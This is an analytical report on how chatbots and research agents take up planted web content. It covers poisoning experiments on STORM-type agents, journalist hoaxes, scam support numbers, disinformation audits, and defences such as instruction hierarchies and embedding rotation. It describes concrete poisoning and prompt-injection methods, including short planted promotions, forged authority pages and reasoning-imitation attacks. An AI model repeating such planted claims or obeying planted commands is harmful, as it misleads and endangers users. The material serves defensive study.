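| A forged authority and two pages that cite it | 65.9% → 68.2% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| Average of all six kinds | 31.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 12.9% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

The prompt reduced the average for all three models, but it made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash when the planted pages included a forged authority. The prompt requires independent sources, and an attacker who supplies three pages can appear to meet that requirement, so it may have helped less than it would against a single false page. MiniMax, however, resisted the three agreeing pages much better with the prompt. The researchers didn't measure whether the prompt also made these models reject more legitimate products.

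The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. When the researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw with near-default settings, Gemini 3 Flash's rate for a forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%, while the other two models' rates fell. They did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

### Research agents and a few editable pages

Deep-research agents run many searches on a question and combine the results into a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that the searches often led back to the same pages, many of which the public could edit. This could reduce the protection against a single bad page that an agent should get from reading dozens.

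The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and over half of it came from Reddit. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM retrieved 163 of these recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

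The questions on each topic were mostly rewordings of one to three originals, which makes this overlap less surprising. All 11 questions about vacuum cleaners, for example, asked about the same two products. The finding is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact words, but weaker evidence that a few pages dominate a whole subject. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose topics on which people ask one another for advice, such as restaurants and cancelling a broadband contract. For weight-loss supplements, no system had more than one recurring page.

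### The effect of thirteen words

The researchers simulated attacks by intercepting search results before they reached the agent and adding text to chosen pages, so nothing false appeared on the real web. For each topic and system, they picked the user-generated page that came up most often. They then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the page's search summary, which is usually about 25 words long. In one case, 12 added words praised a restaurant called Sol Azteca, and Co-STORM's report on Mexican food near Austin described it as "highly recommended".

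Zhang and colleagues separate two of the steps in the chain. Exposure means that a search returned the altered page and its text reached the agent. A mention means that the final report named the invented product. No report named it without exposure, so:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

Exposure occurred in 60.6% of Co-STORM runs. The report named the product in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs.

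| System | Exposure | Product named, given exposure | Product named, all runs | Altered page cited, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

The paper's abstract states that the agents cited the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of reports, but the results support the introduction, which gives that range as the share of reports that named the product when the altered text reached the agent. OmniThink had the lowest rate (37.8%) and Co-STORM the highest (50.6%). Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product and 34% to 61% cited the altered page.

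A citation alone is weak evidence that an attack worked. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but named the product only about half the time. The page also contained genuine text, which may be why Co-STORM cited it. Counting mentions of the product can also mislead, since a report that warned against the product would still count as mentioning it.

The simulated attacks probably gave the planted text more exposure than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers chose their target pages from the systems' own search records, which outsiders wouldn't normally have. They also added the text directly to the search summary, whereas a search engine might not quote a real Reddit comment. They did not test how long such comments would survive moderation.

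A second experiment avoided the assumption about summaries by giving the agents full Reddit threads of about 1,000 words, with about 130 promotional words at the end of up to three threads. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. When agents were exposed to it, their reports still named the product 52.5% of the time for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the rates for one altered summary, but a closer match is three altered summaries, which gave 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. Surrounding the planted text with a long discussion therefore reduced its effect by about 9 to 12 percentage points.

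The type of product also mattered. In exposed reports, the three systems named an invented roadside assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency 0% to 30% of the time. Figures for single topics are unreliable, however. On the topic of cancelling a broadband contract, Co-STORM named the invented service in 41% of exposed reports in the main test and 72% in a separate test with a similar number of added words. Judging by the percentages, both figures are based on only 17 or 18 reports.

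The researchers later tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about medical supplements, after moderators of a Reddit forum on the subject reported similar attempts at manipulation. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, named the compound. The paper calls these recommendations, but the software only searched the reports for the compound's name. One report mentioned it as something users had switched to, which is a weaker endorsement.

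Blocking eight large platforms for user-generated content would prevent this attack through those sites. When the researchers tried it on Co-STORM, a model judge's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still say blocking harms quality because it removes first-hand advice, a loss their rating may not reflect. This is plausible, but their data don't show it. Filters that look for unnatural writing didn't help, because the planted text was slightly more fluent than genuine comments.

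All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than those in SearchGEO, so the results may overstate how often agents running on newer models would name the product. Attacking commercial agents would have meant publishing false text on the real web, so Zhang and colleagues only counted the sources those agents cited when answering the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI Deep Research's. An attack through Reddit therefore seems more likely to reach Gemini's agent, though agents may also read pages they don't cite.

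## Cases and audits of public chatbots

Researchers who simulate attacks usually keep their false text off the real web, but a few people have published false pages to see whether commercial chatbots would repeat them. Others have asked chatbots about falsehoods already in circulation. These tests cover products that people use, but the testers normally can't see what was in the context window when the chatbot answered.

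### A champion hot-dog eater

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he ranked himself first at a South Dakota contest that never took place, ahead of real reporters who had agreed to appear and people he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which summarises his BBC story, the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

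The topic is close to a pure data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend for it is a flat line, meaning that hardly anyone looks it up. The chatbots presumably had no information about any other champion for the page to contradict. The test therefore shows dependence, but not deference as defined earlier.

The chatbots did have reason to doubt the ranking, because it appeared on the website of the man it ranked first. Someone who wants to be known as a champion will write such a page whether or not he has won anything, so by the earlier calculation the page should barely change the odds that he is one. Germain argues that people who visited the page would see whose website it was, whereas people who read a chatbot's answer often don't follow the link. An answer that credited the ranking to Germain's own website would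 have given readers the same warning.

It's hard to say why Claude didn't repeat the claim. The model may have read the page and rejected it, or its search may never have returned the page. Suppose one chatbot finds a false page 10% of the time and adopts its claim 90% of the time it does, while another finds the page 90% of the time and adopts the claim in 10% of those cases. Both repeat the claim 9% of the time, although the first is much more likely to accept what it reads. A tester could remove the search step by pasting the article into each chatbot, but the text would then come from the user, which might also affect the answer.

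Germain wrote a similar page about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When Kendra Pierre-Louis looked up the topic while interviewing him for Scientific American, Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first at a later contest in Paris, but Google or ChatGPT (Germain couldn't remember which) still named him as champion. He thinks this was because more pages contained his claim by then, including a couple of blog posts and his own BBC story, which explained that the claim was false.

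If he is right, exposing the hoax helped to spread it. Search software could cause this by ranking a claim higher whenever another page mentions it, even to debunk it. The model could also cause it, as in the context hijacking experiments, where denying a false answer made GPT-2 more likely to give it. A chatbot that called Germain the champion after reading the BBC story would have made a much worse mistake than one that had read only his page, but an outside observer would see the same answer from both.

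### Google's spam policy

Germain says that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google updated its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. Google warns that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, reports that the update only clarified that Google's existing rules cover AI-generated answers.

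Enforcing the policy can make a false page less likely to reach the model, but it doesn't change how the model treats a page that gets through. The policy lists practices such as hidden text, copied articles and large numbers of low-value pages. Germain's single article doesn't obviously fit any of them, so Google would first have to find the page and recognise that he wrote it to deceive.

Companies also promote themselves online in less obvious ways than inventing a hot-dog contest. Germain mentions an unnamed study of questions asking for the best product or service in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. The figure counts citations, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT recommended those companies.

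Marketplace, an American business news programme, describes a researcher who invented a brand of deodorant and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. This is more surprising than the hot-dog result, because many genuine pages compare deodorants. But one success doesn't show how many questions or planted pages the researcher needed.

### An invented disease

In 2026, *Nature* reported on a similar test in which researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* treats the case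 as a sign that both chatbots and their users are vulnerable, even to obviously wrong information.

An invented disease is a data void by design, since no genuine doctor has written about it. The lack of other pages is evidence that the disease may not exist, because a real one would normally appear in textbooks, hospital websites and many papers by unconnected researchers. A chatbot that found only a few preprints (papers posted online without peer review) could have pointed this out. The answers alone don't show whether a chatbot found the papers in a search or had learned about them in training. If it had learned about them in training, the error didn't come from its context.

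According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, three researchers in India also took the preprints as genuine and cited them in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper. Until then, the paper could have misled chatbots further, because a search could return a journal article that seemed to confirm the preprints. The attack that worked best in SearchGEO had a similar structure, with one false source and others that cited it.

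### False support numbers and cloned shops

Fraudsters use the same method to make money. In September 2026, the security firm Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which criminals publish false customer-service numbers, hoping that chatbots will repeat them. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reports that they plant the numbers in posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages. One example is a false number for HP printer support. The criminals combine pages on university and government sites with forum posts and reviews, so a false number can seem to be confirmed by both official and independent sources.

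Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* adds that some of the phone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters, which get them past filters but don't stop AI systems from reading them. Removing a page may not help, because archived copies can still reach a chatbot. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian news report, says that the researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details.

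The firm counted at least 374 companies that the criminals impersonated, including Delta, Lufthansa and Bank of America. Nobody has checked this figure independently, and it doesn't show how often chatbots give out a false phone number. Estimating that would require asking several chatbots for each company's phone number many times and comparing the answers with the company's own website. Nobody knows how many people the fraud has cheated.

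The firm's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws does not cover misleading AI-generated information. The reply is compatible with Google's spam policy, which treats the same behaviour as a problem with search results. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

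OpenAI's reason is weak if the fault is intermittent. If a chatbot gives a false number in one of every five runs, a single retest would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten independent retests would all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A single screenshot shows that the fault occurred, but not how often it occurs.

Before Vigilance Security reported this kind of fraud, Gizmodo had covered a report by Aurascape, another security firm, which found planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Both firms sell security products, so they have some interest in making the problem look large. Their separate reports make it more likely that the fraud is real, but give little evidence of how common it is.

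TechSpot's *PSA* describes a related fraud that uses copied websites. Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to fake versions of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Russell & Bromley had collapsed in January 2026 and no longer had its own website, which left a data void. Dunelm still has its own site, so a data void makes this kind of fraud easier but isn't required.

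Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, which suggests that the links came from a search rather than the model's weights. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the model could have recognised the sites as copies. One site used the name "therussellbromleyofficial", a false sign of authority much like the "official site" line discussed earlier.

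### Two audits of Russian disinformation

These cases show that public chatbots sometimes repeat planted falsehoods, but not how often. Journalists and security firms have little reason to publish tests in which nothing happened, though Notopoulos's failure is an exception. An audit partly solves this problem by fixing a list of questions in advance and counting all the answers. Two audits published in 2025 measured how often chatbots repeated pro-Russian disinformation and got very different rates.

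Both looked at the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has about 150 websites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of these sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, thinks the intended audience may be AI systems. The group calls this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

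NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published its audit of ten chatbots in March 2025. It tested each chatbot on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, using three different prompts per story. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, all ten repeated some of the disinformation and seven cited the network's articles.

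In the other audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about Kremlin-linked claims. They doubted that grooming explained the references they found and attributed them to gaps in reliable information. The results appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and are summarised in an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

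| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, with three prompts each | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, asked from Manchester and Bern |
| Answers that repeated disinformation | 33% | 5% |
| Citations | 7 of 10 chatbots cited the network at least once | 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites |

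The citation figures aren't comparable, because one counts chatbots and the other counts answers. Counting chatbots makes a problem look more widespread. If a chatbot repeated disinformation in 5% of its answers, it would have about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 45 independent answers.

As with Co-STORM's reports, an answer could cite a source without repeating its claim. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, at least 3% of answers (8% minus 5%) must have referred to a disinformation site without repeating disinformation, perhaps to correct it.

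### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The choice of chatbots probably doesn't explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. The ten chatbots NewsGuard audited included the four that Alyukov and colleagues tested. If those four had repeated disinformation 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to average about 52% for the overall rate to reach 33%. Changes to the products may have contributed to the gap, but Alyukov and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025, only about three months after NewsGuard published its report.

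The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. NewsGuard based them on stories that the Pravda network had published, so at least one false page existed for every question. Some of those stories may have had few reliable pages to contradict them. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that a handful of unreliable sources can have a large effect on the answer, particularly for niche topics and news that is split between languages.

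An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot repeats disinformation in 40% of its answers to questions in a data void and 2% of its answers to well-covered questions. If v is the share of an audit's questions that fall in a data void, the overall rate will be:

rate = v × 40% + (1 − v) × 2%

An audit would report a rate of 32% if 80% of its questions were in data voids, and 5% if only 8% were. The same chatbot, behaving the same way, could therefore produce both published figures. To test whether this explains the real gap, an auditor would have to count the reliable pages available for each question before asking it, then compare the rates for well-covered and poorly covered questions.

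The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A user who asks why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, banned the social network Truth Social, rather than whether he did, has already assumed that the ban happened, and a chatbot may go along with the assumption even if its search returns nothing false. An audit that mixes these wordings measures agreement with the user as well as reliance on web pages.

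Neither 33% nor 5% measures how often a chatbot will give an ordinary user disinformation. Most people's questions have nothing to do with stories from the Pravda network, so the rate across all questions must be far lower than 33%. NewsGuard's figure may be more relevant for someone who has just seen one of those stories on social media and asks a chatbot about it.

A chatbot's answer can also change because the web has changed. The article from UTS describes an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's stories, one about the supposed ban and one claiming that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. In late 2025, after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the stories, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers. The models may have improved, or their searches may have found fact-checks that rank higher than the false pages. Two questions are too few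 to say much about either explanation.

### Grooming and data voids

Data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as alternatives. Someone may publish a false page to influence chatbots ("grooming"), and the page may then reach the answer because the question has few reliable answers (a "data void"). A propagandist would do well to look for such questions, and Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that hostile states may be doing this. A low overall rate shows that such efforts have had limited success, but it doesn't rule them out.

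Grooming could put false pages into a model's training data or into a chatbot's search results when a user asks a question. A link to one of the network's pages is evidence that the search found it. If an answer has no link, the claim could have come from either the context or the weights. Auditors could help to distinguish the two sources by asking each question with web search on and then off, in products that allow it.

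Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake think tank that *The Guardian* reported on in August 2026. Its website published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, the Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and the firm created the site. This is good evidence that someone was willing to pay to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

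### Asking Reddit's search the same question three times

A much larger audit from September 2026, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), studied how Reddit Answers selects and rewrites what people post. This feature searches Reddit discussions and combines them into a single answer. The researchers asked it 10,000 questions three times each and collected the full discussions behind its answers, a total of 14.68 million comments.

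The questions came from posts in 20 communities where people seek advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. A language model shortened each post into a search query because Reddit Answers refused about 75% of the posts when researchers submitted them in full. The audit didn't test whether the answers were true, so it doesn't show how often Reddit Answers repeats false claims. It covered only this product, so it provides no direct evidence about chatbots that search the whole web.

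It does help show how much of an answer depends on the search, which the other audits leave open. When the same question produced different answers, most of the variation came from which discussions the system retrieved. A user who gets a false answer once and a true one the next time may be seeing a change in the search results rather than in the model's judgment. This is also a reason to be careful with any audit that asks each question only once.

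Within the discussions it retrieved, Reddit Answers strongly favored comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use comments written in formal language or as instructions than comments about personal experience. This suggests that someone planting a false comment would benefit from getting votes for it and writing it as confident advice. It doesn't prove that the system selects comments for popularity rather than accuracy, since users may vote for comments because they are helpful.

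The rewriting also removed information about where a claim came from. "I" and "my" were much less common in the answers than in the comments behind them. Suppose someone writes, "I stopped taking the tablets and my headaches went away." An answer saying that stopping the tablets can relieve headaches turns one person's experience into general advice, and the reader loses the main reason to be cautious. Reddit Answers links its direct quotations to the original comments, so readers can check those, but it paraphrases the surrounding text in its own voice.

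## Attempts to make models weigh the source

Developers have tried to control how models treat their context by training them differently, changing how text enters the model and adding software around it. The results also help show how much the architecture determines this behaviour.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave and use it in training. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described.

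In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the authority of an instruction depends on who gave it. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its messages to the model, the developer's instructions and the user's. Tool results, attached files, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks whether a comment on a blog post is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and tells language models that it is definitely not spam, but the model should still answer "yes".

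Without exceptions, this rule would make coding assistants much less useful. Someone who asks for a new feature usually wants the assistant to follow the project's README, which reaches the model as a tool result. OpenAI therefore allows users to delegate authority to such files, even by implication, which it clarified in October 2025 according to its *Model Release Notes*. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious harm. It also has to consider where the file came from. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and an arbitrary web page deserves none.

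A genuine source can also contain a false instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step to the page that says to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this is an odd request from an IT department and check with the user before doing anything.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the business that has built a product on Claude, and the user) from everything else in the context. Other sources include search results, documents, tool results, and copies of Claude reporting back on work it assigned them. Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly but should take into account that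 the email contains them.

That last point connects obedience with deference. A model can avoid obeying the museum page's hidden line about the gift shop by skipping it. If the model also treats the line as a sign that the page may not be honest, it has a reason to doubt the closing time the page gives.

Anthropic also says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. In this report's terms, Anthropic wants a model that is not provenance-blind. This guidance is not evidence that Claude behaves this way, and Claude must still judge which websites are unreliable.

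OpenAI's ranking, by contrast, applies to instructions. A web page ranked lowest may still give a museum's correct closing time, and a user who asked for a search presumably wants the model to use the results. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to the question of what a model should believe.

### A boundary that databases have and models lack

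David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that anyone can enforce such a ranking completely. He compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands separately from the text that a visitor typed into a form, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so training it to favor real instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

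He therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special access on their behalf. Since he expects some attacks to succeed, he recommends using ordinary software that the attacks can't influence to limit what the model can do. For example, while a model is reading a stranger's email, it shouldn't have access to tools that the stranger wouldn't be allowed to use.

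This limits the damage from obedience but doesn't make the model better at judging sources. It also doesn't protect against the false museum page, because the model needs no special access to tell a visitor the wrong closing time.

David C's argument is about guarantees. He accepts that training and marking can make attacks less likely to work, so a good test result wouldn't refute him. Tests can measure how much less likely attacks become and whether the improvement extends to attacks left out of the training.

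### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers introduced this kind of training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They built two kinds of training example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one. They split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the conversation. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

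In the second kind, the instructions conflicted, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They put every instruction inside a web page or other tool result in this second kind. For the museum page, the target would be the answer the model gives when the line about the gift shop is missing. The page's closing time would appear in both versions, so this training wouldn't teach the model to trust it less.

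The trained version of GPT-3.5 resisted attacks much better, including kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training. It also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent version that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The company identified three ways this can go wrong. A model may understand the ranking but fail because an instruction is too complicated. If another model decides the rewards, that model may misjudge a subtle conflict. And the model being trained can earn high rewards by refusing everything.

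OpenAI's training set, IH-Challenge, consists of deliberately simple conflicts. For example, a higher-ranked message might tell the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", followed by a lower-ranked message meant to make it write something else. A short computer program checks whether the response obeys the higher-ranked message, so no model has to judge it. OpenAI also designed the tasks so that no single trick, such as refusing, earns a high reward on all of them.

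The company trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original. A higher score is better on every test:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from an online prompt-injection game, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user messages | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 0.86 | 0.86 |
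| Avoiding needless refusals on IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat responses preferred to those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI labels the lower half of this comparison "No capability regressions". That is fair for the science questions, but both measures of how much people or graders liked the model's chat responses fell slightly. The trained model also did better at resisting commands hidden in tool results on two tests, one public and one internal.

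The two models differ only in the extra training, so the architecture does not fix how readily a model obeys lower-ranked instructions. The training is still far from a guarantee against attacks. If the first row gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time before the extra training (1 − 0.76¹⁰) and 61% of the time after it (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The underlying figures are OpenAI's own and cover one small model.

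IH-Challenge's tasks are simple so that they are easy to grade, and as a result they don't address whether models defer to false claims in their context. A program can check whether a response is "Yes" or "No" without any facts about the world, but rewarding a model for rejecting a false closing time would require knowing the true one.

### Whether the ranking holds

Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the ranking with conflicts that required almost no judgment, such as two incompatible instructions about how to format an answer. They put one in the system message and the other in the user's message, and checked which one the model followed. Models didn't reliably follow the system message. They tended to prefer certain kinds of formatting, regardless of which message contained the instruction. Ye and colleagues cite this experiment as one of two in which swapping instructions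 between roles often left the output unchanged.

Geng and colleagues then described the conflicting instructions as coming from people of different authority or expertise, or from a majority. These descriptions influenced the models more than the role tags did. This is awkward for developers, because anyone who can write to the context can claim to be an expert. The result resembles that of the experiment in which models favored records from an invented civil registry. Both suggest that models learn a lot in pretraining about which people tend to be obeyed and believed, and that this competes with the influence of role tags, which models learn about later and from much less text.

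This experiment tested conflicts between system and user messages, so it doesn't show how often the same models would follow instructions on a web page. The models also predate IH-Challenge, whose results suggest that developers have since found ways to improve how models rank instructions from different sources.

Higher test scores may still not show that a model weighs the source of a command. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a planted command. It could detect that the command is in a tool result and ignore it for that reason, which should work however the command is worded. Or it could recognise the command, such as a request to send out a private file, as something it learned to refuse in training, which might fail on an unfamiliar request. They favour the second explanation for current defences, partly because of their probes of how models represent roles.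 They also cite work by Nasr and colleagues, in which human testers nearly always broke through the defences of models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Their own attacks on a web-browsing agent show the same gap. Ordinary planted commands worked in 0% to 2% of trials on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked in 26%. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the attacks worked in 56% to 70% of trials on every model.

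OpenAI's results are some evidence against the memorization account, because a model trained on simple formatting conflicts also improved on quite different attacks. But OpenAI's internal test of hidden commands used a fixed set of attacks, whereas an attacker can try another when one fails. Ye and colleagues had already used their imitation attack on GPT-5 Mini in ordinary chat. Repeating it on the version trained with IH-Challenge would help show whether the model has learned to use the tags or only to recognise more attacks.

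### Marking every token as data

Role tags appear only at the edges of a passage, so a model has to keep track of the passage's role across all the text in between. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) instead marks each token through its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. Normally, a word such as "recommend" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all tokens in data, such as the web page, by 90 degrees and leaves those in instructions unchanged.

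The rotation works on the numbers two at a time:

(a, b) becomes (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original (3 × −1 + 1 × 3 = 0). The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original pair, and it adds no weights. The model then goes through instruction tuning with the rotation in place, so that it learns what the difference means.

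An attacker can't produce this mark by writing text. A web page can imitate a user's style or include the words "official instruction", but the software rotates those words along with the rest of the page. This comes as close as any method described here to the separation David C finds missing. It still isn't a guarantee, because the rotated tokens enter the same layers as the others, and only training determines how the model responds to them.

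To measure separation, the researchers use pairs of prompts that contain an extra instruction with an easily recognised answer. Suppose the task is to summarise an article, and the extra instruction is to name the colour of a clear sky. In one prompt this instruction is part of the request, and in the other it is inside the article. The score is

separation = cases where the model obeys only the request ÷ cases where it obeys the request

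Suppose a model names the colour in 90 of 100 cases when the user asks for it. If it ignores the same words in 63 of those 90 cases when they appear in the article, its separation score is 63/90, or 70%. The score leaves out the other ten cases so that a model can't score well just by being bad at following instructions.

Models trained with the rotation had higher separation scores than models given the same tuning without it, and were harder to attack with planted commands, although the training included no examples of attacks. They remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. The main drawback is that a developer has to retrain the model, and the software has to identify which tokens are data. It can do this for a fetched web page, but not for an email that a user has pasted into a message without quotation marks.

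ASIDE also has only two categories, instructions and data. The museum's own page and an anonymous comment are both data, so they get the same rotation. A model could ignore every command in both and still give their claims equal weight.

### Training models to stay with the document

Other researchers want models to defer more to the context. A support assistant that answers from memory instead of the manual may invent a procedure, so its developer wants it to follow the manual. In *Context-DPO* (2024), Bi and colleagues trained models on questions accompanied by documents that contradicted what the models had learned. Each question had two answers, one based on the document and one from memory, and the training rewarded the models for preferring the first. The models became much more likely to follow the document.

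*FaithEval* (Ming and colleagues, 2024) tests for this quality, usually called faithfulness, with three kinds of context. In the first, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should report that it's missing. In the second, two passages disagree, and the model should point out the conflict. In the third, the passage supports a false answer, and the model should give that answer anyway. Even leading models often failed these tests, and larger models weren't consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

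The same behavior counts as a success with the third kind of context but as an error in *ClashEval*, the experiment with altered drug doses. Both ways of scoring are reasonable for their purpose, but a developer can't simply choose one, as a single example shows.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant learned in training that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. The shop then shortens the period to 30 days and adds the new policy to the documents the assistant can retrieve. If a customer asks how long they have, the assistant should answer 30 days. But if the policy hasn't changed and the assistant retrieves a stranger's page that gives the period as 30 days, it should answer 60. In both cases, the assistant learned 60 and the document gives 30. If the two documents are worded similarly, the main difference between them is who wrote them.

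Let r be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, and f the share in which the model follows the document. If one of the two answers is always right, and the model follows true and false documents equally often, then

accuracy = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f)

When documents are right in 80% of conflicts, a model that always follows them gets 80% of the answers right, one that follows half of them at random gets 50%, and one that never follows them gets 20%. Following a random share of the documents never beats the better of always following them and never following them. Training for faithfulness is therefore sensible as long as most documents are right, as they would be in a collection that only the company can edit. The same model becomes a liability when it searches the open web, because someone can add false documents and lower the share that are right.

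To do better than 80%, a model has to follow true documents more often than false ones. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus accepted 90.1% of corrections and 31.3% of errors. At those rates, it would get up to 86% of these conflicts right (0.8 × 0.901 + 0.2 × 0.687). But the documents did not differ in source, and the model seems to have distinguished them by how plausible their claims were and how confident it was in its own answer. Neither would help much with the shop, because 30 days is an ordinary returns period.

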